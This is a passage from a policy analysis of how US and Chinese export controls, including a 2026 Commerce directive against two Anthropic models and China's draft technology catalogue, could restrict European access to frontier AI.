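The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two stages, starting with access for American organisations. On Friday 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made significant progress and that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He mentioned no change for Fable 5. Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the partners were more than 100 companies and institutions, all American. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

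For the next few days, American organisations could use Mythos 5 and European ones could not. This stage fits Mensch's warning better than the shutdown does, because the government was now treating Americans differently from everyone else in practice as well as on paper.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of Tuesday 30 June, after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That was eighteen days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as large companies often do, had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there. A European office lost at least twelve working days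 of access to Fable 5, which had been on sale for less than four when the shutdown began.

Fable 5 was slightly less useful when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Customers everywhere, including Americans, got this version.

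Anthropic also promised to give the US government early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says these commitments partly continue its earlier work with the government. MeriTalk, an American site covering government technology, attributes the models' return to an agreement on safeguards and cooperation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

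Giving US officials early access to models could matter more to Europe than the shutdown did. In June, Commerce acted three days after the release, when European customers already had Fable 5, so their loss was public. Officials who test a model before release can object before anyone in Europe has used it. The developer might then delay or drop the foreign release without any public order, and Europeans would have little to complain about because they would not have lost a service. This is one way that models could fail to reach Europe at all, as Mensch warned.

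### The effect on European companies and on ENISA

There seems to be no published estimate of what the shutdown cost European companies. The cost was probably small, because few firms can have built anything important on a model in its first week, and the older Claude models stayed online. The same order issued a year after a model's release would affect many more systems.

The best-documented European case is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been trying to get access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it access after meeting the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up secure arrangements for using the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer but wanted "a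 clear picture on the potential risks", according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. He expected a new wave of powerful models after Mythos.

Accounts differ on how far the talks had progressed when the Commerce Department intervened. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the EU was negotiating an agreement for ENISA in early June, shortly before the order. A source told Agence Europe at the time that the two sides still had to agree on terms and conditions. Both accounts can be true if the agreement was only in principle. In either case, the order interrupted preparations, and ENISA did not lose a tool it was already using.

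On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Regnier credited "constructive collaboration with Anthropic". The EU got access three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then, Mythos 5.1 had been out for nine days, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not have access to it.

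The June directive accounts for only part of the delay. It was in force for eighteen of the ninety-three days between the release of Mythos 5 and the Commission's confirmation. Negotiations over security and terms presumably took up much of the rest.

Washington still had influence over access to the models after it lifted the order. On 30 June Anthropic said it was continuing to coordinate with the US government on giving Mythos 5 to more American and international partners, and it said much the same about Mythos 5.1 in September. The technology site tbreak, which checked what customers in the United Arab Emirates could use, found that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. Europeans still had to wait, even though no public export order against Mythos was in force.

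The public record doesn't show whether the government was asking Anthropic to hold back or the company was being careful after June. The result was the same for a European security team, and it was harder to challenge than the June directive because there was no formal decision to appeal.

### What Europeans can use now

The gap between American and European customers has since narrowed. The table shows what was open to Europeans at each stage.

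| Period in 2026 | Fable | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5, on general sale | Mythos 5, for a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 30 June | Nothing | Nothing (some US organisations from 26 June) |
| July and August | Fable 5, on general sale | Wider access to Mythos 5 still under discussion with Washington |
| September | Fable 5.1, on general sale | Mythos 5 for ENISA; Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only |
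| From October | Fable 5.1, on general sale | Mythos 5.1, by application |
| From 9 November | Fable 5.2, on general sale | Mythos 5.2, by application |

Fable 5.2, the simpler case, is available to all users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, offers it on the paid plans, through the API and through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, with no condition about the customer's nationality. Anthropic has sold Claude in the EU since 2024. A manufacturer in Stuttgart can therefore use the company's strongest general-purpose model today. The manufacturer's questions about cybersecurity or biology may go to a weaker model, but this happens to American customers as well.

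Customers have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work and lists no nationality requirement for any of them. The first, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and checking for vulnerabilities. Companies and individuals can apply, passports and national identity cards are accepted as proof of identity, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The second, Red Team Access, is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test their own or their clients' defences. Government teams can also apply. Biomedical researchers have a separate programme.

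The third level, Specialized Access, is for teams that test the most critical systems, such as power grids and the infrastructure banks use to transfer money. Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government". A German grid operator wouldn't need this access for ordinary defensive work, but American officials would have a say in whether it could use Mythos 5.2 to simulate the most dangerous attacks on its own network.

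Europeans can therefore request Mythos 5.2, which they could not do with Mythos 5.1 in September. It is less clear whether they are getting it. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the model's users only as vetted organisations and does not give their countries. There also seems to be no public confirmation that ENISA has moved from Mythos 5 to a later version.

Applicants now have to prove who they are, and companies also supply their legal name, address and registration number. If Commerce sent another letter like the one in June, Anthropic could probably tell many of its American Mythos customers from its foreign ones, and would have less reason to switch the model off for everybody.

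## Is the United States likely to restrict frontier models again?

The United States probably will, because it never quite stopped. After the Commerce Department lifted the June directive, Anthropic still coordinated with the US government over who else could have Mythos 5. American officials have also reportedly held back several models, though the dates aren't public, and asked AI companies to pause a line of research. But no official document from July to December 2026 seems to propose cutting Europe off from American models in general. Most of the limits now in force apply to Americans too, although American organisations have twice had a Mythos model while organisations abroad did not. European customers have more reason to expect that the next model will arrive late, or without some of its abilities, than that they will never get it.

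### Encryption and software flaws

VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the practice to a secret regulatory regime.

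This is weak evidence for such a significant claim. VandeHei doesn't name the models, and "several" may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model that officials rejected may also have come out a month later with better safeguards. But if he is right, the US government is already restricting models without public orders. Blocking a release entirely affects American and European customers alike. Europeans do worse only if officials let some American users have the model first, which outsiders would struggle to notice if they didn't know the model existed.

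VandeHei traces the latest alarm to the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

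In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They announced no pause. They defend the research on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time, and they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

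None of these steps singles out Europeans. The requested pause concerned work inside the companies, and the new safeguards presumably apply to every customer. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials are worried partly that China could steal the work. That worry is a good reason to guard the weights and the unpublished mathematics, but it hardly justifies stopping an insurer in Munich from sending requests to a model in Virginia. It could, however, make officials more reluctant to let American companies keep their best weights in data centres abroad, which would affect European customers who want a model to run inside the EU.

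The worry about encryption should also ease as organisations move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, though many others will surely take longer. The worry about ordinary software flaws, which prompted the June directive, has no such end date, because programmers keep writing software with new flaws.

A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Europeans and Americans run much of the same software, so the US government has some interest in letting a German bank's security team use such a model. In June, however, it put American defenders first. Some of Anthropic's American partners also had to wait, according to the company's statement in MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, so officials considered more than nationality.

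### Government review before release

Officials can now see most American frontier models early. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). These agreements built on ones that OpenAI and Anthropic signed during the Biden years. Anthropic promised further early access in the June settlement.

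Early review need not disadvantage allies. A government could use it to clear a model for everyone, and a developer that has satisfied the testers may be less likely to face official objections three days after launch. But the testers work for the United States, and no ally has an equivalent say over the release. If the testers were unsure about a model, the easiest compromise would be to give it to trusted American organisations and make the rest of the world wait, as the Commerce Department did on 26 June.

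Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that goes further, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

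These proposals would treat allies and Americans much alike. If the government blocks a training run, nobody gets the model. The waiting period applies to a developer's internal use of a model, so it need not delay sales, and it might give European developers slightly more time to catch up. Europeans would still depend on decisions that American officials made with American interests in mind. The administration shows little sign of adopting the plan. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

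### What the September accord says about foreign customers

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, since the administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. Each company agreed to set up:

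1. internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a detailed account from the Indian news agency ANI, mentions no limit on foreign sales. It mentions no protection for them either. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later, but for now the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is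 an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation while noting that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

The accord might help European customers indirectly, because Commerce and a developer could base their arguments on an outside auditor's report in another dispute like the one in June. But the companies do not seem to have obtained any promise that Commerce would read such a report before sending another letter.

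### The policy of exporting American AI

The administration's trade policy is the strongest official argument against restriction. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which directed the Commerce Department to set up a programme in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

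U.S. officials have continued to promote American AI abroad. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offered allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" in February. "Sovereign" is used loosely here, since American export rules can still apply to American equipment and models after they arrive. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, announced new controls on chips while saying that the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

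The United States wants the world to build on its AI, which gives it a strong reason not to make customers doubt the supply, but this policy was already almost a year old when Commerce issued the June directive. The National (2026) reported that the State Department announced an expansion of Pax Silica, its AI and supply-chain partnership with friendly countries, in the same month that Commerce cut off those countries' citizens from two models.

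The executive order also requires the export packages to comply with export controls, so officials can restrict a model on security grounds without violating the order. The promotion policy makes a lasting ban on sales to Europe unlikely, because a ban would defeat its purpose. The policy offers much less protection against a sudden order restricting a single model.

### What American companies would lose

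About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a brief Chinese report on the company's IPO filing. The report gives no figure for Europe. Around 47% of sales came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, so a ban on foreign customers would also hurt some of the most powerful companies in America.

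A third of revenue is enough to justify lobbying. But a company could survive losing it, whereas defying the Commerce Department could bring criminal penalties. Anthropic's owners may not be able to make it fight harder next time than it did in June. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a structure in which a trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

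Not everyone in Washington regretted the damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, responded to the shutdown by celebrating his earlier decision to drop Anthropic. His department said it had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. Officials lose little by restricting a supplier they have stopped using, but they would probably be more careful with a company whose models they need every day.

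The filing also lists export controls as a business risk. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article on the filing's warnings about China, reports that Anthropic thinks it may face new limits on serving customers with Chinese links. Future rules could also require it to add technical access controls or limit where it deploys its models. Beijing might respond by restricting access to American models. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such filings, partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic considers new controls likely.

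Zhou describes these warnings as being about China rather than allies, but some European companies could count as Chinese. Kuka, the robot maker in Augsburg, belongs to the Chinese appliance group Midea. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies with majority owners in China. The wording of that policy seems to cover Kuka. A rule based on ownership could therefore cut off part of German industry even if it didn't name Germany.

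### Where the customers would go

American officials also have to consider what foreign customers would use instead. A European company could switch to Mistral, or download a Chinese open-weight model that Washington can't withdraw. Choosing the Chinese model would be especially unwelcome to an administration that set out to reduce dependence on Chinese AI.

This argument works best for models that already have close rivals. If a Chinese model can do nearly the same job, restricting the American one costs its developer sales without making anyone safer. Anthropic made this point about Kimi K2.7 in June, and the Diffusion Rule's exemption for weaker closed models seems to have had a similar rationale.

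Commercial pressure against restriction is much weaker for a model with abilities that no competitor offers, because customers who lose access have no equivalent to switch to. Security officials also have the most reason to want such a model under control. The pressure is therefore weakest when a model is new and most valuable. As rivals catch up, the case for restriction weakens and the cost in lost sales rises.

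If this is right, American restrictions on allies should usually be temporary, and Europe would get each new generation of models some months late. Many companies could tolerate that. The delay would be worse for a bank whose attackers got a better model in the meantime, or for a software firm whose American competitors always got new models first.

### Pending rules and the new Congress

Commerce withdrew its replacement for the Diffusion Rule in March and now appears to have no public proposal for controlling model exports. According to the Bureau's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote its November chip rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. A European government that wanted advance notice of new controls would therefore need good contacts beyond Commerce.

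The intelligence agencies have gained influence too. President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead his AI task force, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly contributed to the choice. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

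The main relevant bill in Congress is still the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A broad version could settle whether Commerce may control API access.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

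More legislation could help or hurt European customers. A statute might give developers the published standards and fair procedure that Anthropic found missing in June, which would make restrictions easier to predict, but it might also make those restrictions permanent. Much of the pressure from Congress concerns chips reaching China, and Morrison Foerster notes predictions of intense oversight on that subject. Members who spend months accusing the administration of being lax towards China may be reluctant to loosen controls on models. The last Democratic administration sorted countries into tiers, which favored Germany over Poland.

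Hearings could at least force officials to explain which models they have held back and why. But the change of control in Congress does not remove the president's existing powers, so Commerce could still send another letter under the 2018 act.

### From a late release to a full ban

Washington has many options short of a ban. The table lists the main ones, roughly from mildest to most severe for a European customer.

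| Restriction | Has it happened? | Did Americans do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Later release abroad | Yes. US organisations regained Mythos 5 first in June, and only they had Mythos 5.1 in September. | Yes |
| Vetted customers only | Yes. Anthropic vets users of Mythos 5.2, and Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. | Not under Mythos 5.2's published terms; in practice it is unclear |
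| Certain abilities withheld | Yes. Fable 5's safeguards block some security work, and Anthropic and OpenAI are adding limits on cryptography. | No known difference for current models |
| Licences by country | Only on paper. The Diffusion Rule set country tiers for closed weights, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply. | Yes, on paper |
| Full ban on foreign users | Yes, for two models from one company, from 12 to 30 June. | On paper; in practice Anthropic cut off almost everyone |

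Officials can start with the most severe restriction on this list. In June the Commerce Department began with the full ban and then moved to a later release abroad, so customers can't count on mild restrictions as an early warning of severe ones.

Withholding abilities is probably the easiest restriction to keep in place, since most customers hardly notice it. A bank that wants help with its accounting software loses little if the model refuses to attack an encryption scheme. The restriction would become more serious if Americans could turn on the withheld abilities and Europeans could not, as happened with strong encryption in web browsers. Anthropic's Specialized Access level, on which the US government has a say, could come to work this way, although nothing in its published terms excludes Europeans.

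Country licences would take more time to introduce but could last longer. In its November chip rule, the administration added Singapore and Brazil to the list because it feared that chips would be diverted to China, which shows that it is willing to use such licences against countries it is on good terms with. None of the five countries it added is in Europe. A similar rule for models would presumably apply first to places where officials suspected diversion, and most EU countries would be considered later.

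Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of a new American restriction on allies, though lawyers and journalists have given less precise judgements. Greenberg Traurig called the June directive an escalation in the use of export controls, with broad implications for developing and deploying AI. VandeHei, who describes the heaviest government involvement, regards it as smart and proactive and does not predict that allies will be cut off.

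Another short-notice order against a single model is quite plausible. Commerce still has the same legal tools, new models keep gaining abilities that worry the NSA, and the September accord doesn't seem to rule out such an order. A lasting ban on all American frontier models for all of Europe seems much less likely. It would destroy the export programme and push allies towards Chinese suppliers, and the AI companies, Amazon and Google would all lose money. Washington would probably need a far stronger motive than it had in June, such as a serious break with Europe or an attack it traced to a model's foreign users.

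## Could China withhold its models from Europe?

China could withhold its models, and it has begun writing the rules that would let it. On 16 October 2026, a little over two weeks before Mensch spoke, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of AI technologies, including large models, that companies would need a licence to export or could not export at all. dpa cites no evidence for Mensch's warning about China, so it is unclear whether he had this draft in mind. The draft is much milder than his warning suggests. Chinese developers could keep publishing their weights under a licence that the government grants more or less automatically, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models through an API.

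### China's two control systems

The stricter of China's two systems rests on the Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020. It covers military and nuclear items, dual-use items and anything else the government links to national security, including technical data. The authorities can put temporary controls on an unlisted item for up to two years, and can forbid exports of a controlled item to a particular country. Article 48 lets China retaliate against a country that abuses export controls in ways that harm China.

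In October 2025 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) applied this law to know-how for mining and processing rare earths, metals used in many magnets and motors. *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (MOFCOM, 2025) requires exporters to get a licence even for design drawings, process parameters and simulation data. Model weights are also data, so the law could presumably cover them. China suspended the notice for a year that November, during a trade truce with the United States.

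The milder system, based on the Foreign Trade Law, is a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. In August 2020 the ministries added technology that uses people's data to recommend content to them. The Trump administration was then trying to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business, and the new entry meant that ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to hand over the algorithm. China has controlled exports of a civilian algorithm for six years. A revision in July 2025 mainly concerned battery materials. According to the notice for that revision, MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), dual-use technology falls under the stricter system.

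The October draft would add AI models to the catalogue, so Beijing, like Washington, is treating them as sensitive civilian technology rather than as weapons.

### The October draft

MOFCOM's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biotechnology and solar power. The ministries would ban some exports outright, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Models with at least two trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

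A commerce ministry spokesperson explained how the rules would apply to different ways of selling a model abroad. The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table is based on the spokesperson's answers in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How a European company gets the model | What the Chinese developer would need |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | Nothing |
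| New weights that the developer publishes | An automatic licence |
| API, app or website | Nothing |
| A light version running on the customer's own devices | Nothing |
| A restricted model in the developer's own cloud in Europe | An automatic licence |
| A restricted model on the customer's servers, under a private contract | Presumably an ordinary licence, which the ministry can refuse |

The ministry promises that developers who publish their technology can export it more or less as soon as they report it. But they would still need a licence, even if it were granted automatically, so Beijing would hear about each major release beforehand. It could also later make the licence harder to get without adding anything to the catalogue.

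The draft is almost the reverse of the June directive, which cut off customers who used models over a network. Beijing would leave network use alone and supervise the weights instead. That would suit many European companies badly, because they chose open weights to avoid sending their data to someone else's servers.

It is hard to tell how the draft would treat a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. The draft would restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws and ban the malicious-code technology, and a strong coding model may be able to both find flaws and write malicious code. The spokesperson did not explain how the ministry would classify such a model. On a strict reading, the best Chinese models might have to remain in China, for much the same reason that Washington acted against Fable 5.

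The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version seems to have come out by early December. But one part has applied since 16 October. Exporters must register before they license a listed technology for use abroad or transfer its ownership, and must tell the ministry who will receive it and for what purpose. It isn't obvious whether publishing weights for anyone to download counts as licensing them abroad. Z.ai still published its GLM-5.3 weights within a week of the notice, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

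### Would Beijing want to?

In the summer, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss a harsher step, limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July. The talks also covered unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* describes three tiers that a panel of Chinese legal scholars had suggested: a light filing for basic tools, a security review for stronger ones, and no foreign access to the most sensitive.

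People in the industry warned regulators against tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the October draft. The exemption for API access looks like a concession to them, though it may just make the rules easier to administer.

China also gains a good deal from openness. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which leads to more adoption. By March, outside developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. In July a Chinese official put worldwide downloads of the country's open models above 10 billion (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026), though that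 figure overstates adoption because one company's servers can download the same model many times.

President Xi Jinping has endorsed both openness and control. In a July speech he called for encouraging open source, and his next principle was to keep AI secure and controllable. Many observers took the first principle as settling the matter, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points to the second and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the October draft similarly in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but is not doing so.

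Mensch's warning about Chinese models may become more plausible as those models improve. A developer that is behind can win users by giving its weights away, but if it took the lead, it could charge for them, and its government would have more to protect. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts were already warning of a regulatory shift in July, as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 closed in on the frontier.

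### Could Beijing single out Europe?

China aims some export controls at particular countries. *中国出口管制的常态化演进*, a law firm's review (蒋, 熊 and 时, 2026), describes a January 2026 ban on all dual-use exports to military users in Japan and to anyone else who would use them to build up Japan's military strength. China has done something similar to Europe. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, Beijing stopped the company's Chinese operation from exporting chips, and European carmakers scrambled for supplies.

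Open-weight models give China little leverage in such a dispute. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but if a developer posts weights online for users in Brazil, anyone in Belgium can copy them. To keep an open model from Europe, China would have to keep it from nearly everyone, including the developing countries it says it wants to help with AI. With a closed model, China could target Europe much more precisely by telling the developer to refuse European accounts.

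### What a company with the weights can keep

Even if Beijing withheld new models, a European company could keep the Chinese models it has already downloaded and continue adapting them to its own data. These models would become outdated, because they would contain no information about events after their training, their developers would no longer fix their faults, and competitors with newer models would gain an advantage. But this would happen over months, which would give the company time to find a replacement.

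This protects only those who have a copy. Many firms use Chinese models through a hosting company, which could stop offering them. Keeping a spare copy is cheap. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At four bits per weight, a common level of compression, a model that size takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it requires far more hardware, since just holding the weights in memory would take about eighteen of Nvidia's H100 chips.

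A company also needs permission to use what it has downloaded, and Chinese licences vary a lot:

- **Kimi K2** (Moonshot, July 2025). Anyone may use, change and sell the model. If a product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month, it must prominently display the name "Kimi K2".
- **Qwen3** (Alibaba, April 2025). The open models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that expressly makes the permission irrevocable.
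- **Hunyuan-A13B** (Tencent, June 2025). The licence does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. A German company can download the files but has no right to use them.

Tencent's licence is a small example of what Mensch fears, because it bars Europeans from using a Chinese model. Tencent probably wanted to avoid European regulation, and no export law seems to have been involved. None of these licences binds a developer's future releases, so Moonshot or Alibaba could adopt Tencent's terms for a later model.

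A developer can also stop publishing its best weights. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025, closed while publishing smaller ones, and ByteDance has sold its main Doubao models as a service. Baidu, by contrast, had pursued a closed strategy but then published the weights of some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. These look like commercial decisions, but a European customer has no more protection against a developer closing its models than against an export ban.

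### Europe could shut Chinese models out itself

European authorities have already acted against the Chinese AI app DeepSeek over its handling of users' data, much of which goes to China. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025, and Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google that June to consider removing it from their German app stores. A firm that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers in Frankfurt can use the model without sending users' data to the company.

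Security objections are harder to avoid because they concern the model itself, which might, for example, write code with hidden weaknesses wherever it runs. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that the chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

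A rule like that could affect companies in Europe. Since 2020, US agencies have generally been unable to sign contracts with companies that rely on certain Huawei equipment, even for work unrelated to the contract. If Congress wrote a similar rule for AI, a Bavarian engineering firm that sells to the Pentagon might have to remove Chinese models from its own offices. Germany also gave in to pressure over Huawei after several years, agreeing with its network operators in 2024 that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from their core 5G networks by the end of 2026.

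The Just Security article, written after the release of Kimi K3 intensified the American debate, proposes an alternative to a ban, which is to test all models for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and allow the sale of only those that pass. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such a demand would not delete the copies on European servers, but most companies would stop using a model rather than break the law. European governments can therefore limit the use of downloaded models in a way that Beijing cannot.

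### Compared with the American half

Mensch's warning is weaker for China than for the United States. Washington has cut Europeans off from two models without notice, while there seems to be no public case of Beijing ordering a developer to withhold a model from them. China's October draft is more specific than any current American rule, since the Commerce Department deleted its entry for model weights in November, but it would also let developers keep publishing. Europeans are more likely to lose the next good Chinese model because its developer charges for it or their own governments forbid it than because Beijing withholds it.

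Mensch's worst case, in which Europe loses access to American and Chinese models at the same time, would normally require separate decisions by the two governments. If one restricted exports first, the other would have a reason not to follow, because it could win the first country's customers. A shared fear of AI-assisted hacking might change that. In September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and they could conceivably agree one day not to export certain models. There is no public evidence that they have discussed this.

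## What would European companies lose in a cut-off?

The loss would depend mainly on whether an order covered the newest models, every American model, or American cloud services too. Most European companies would hardly notice a few weeks without the newest models. If they lost every American model, they would have to use weaker ones from China or France, though most could probably switch within weeks or months. Losing American cloud services would be far worse, because many companies use them to store their email, files and customer records, and European providers are too small to serve them all.

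### How many companies use AI

In 2025, 20.0% of EU companies with ten or more employees used some form of AI, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat data on data.europa.eu. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 6.5 percentage points of that increase came between 2024 and 2025. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania, so a cut-off would hit some countries much harder than others.

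Not all of these companies use the kind of AI Mensch was talking about, since Eurostat also counts things like image recognition and robots. More relevantly, 11.8% of companies used AI to analyse written language and 8.8% used it to generate written or spoken language, and many will have done both. The survey probably misses employees who use a chatbot without telling their employer, and all these shares have presumably risen since.

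The figures don't show whose models the companies use, and there seems to be no official count. The cloud market is better documented. The French business think tank Institut de l'Entreprise (2026) reproduces figures from the market research firm Synergy showing that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025. The whole market grew about sixfold over roughly the same period, to €61 billion in 2024, so European providers' sales must have about tripled.

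### Where the €260 billion comes from

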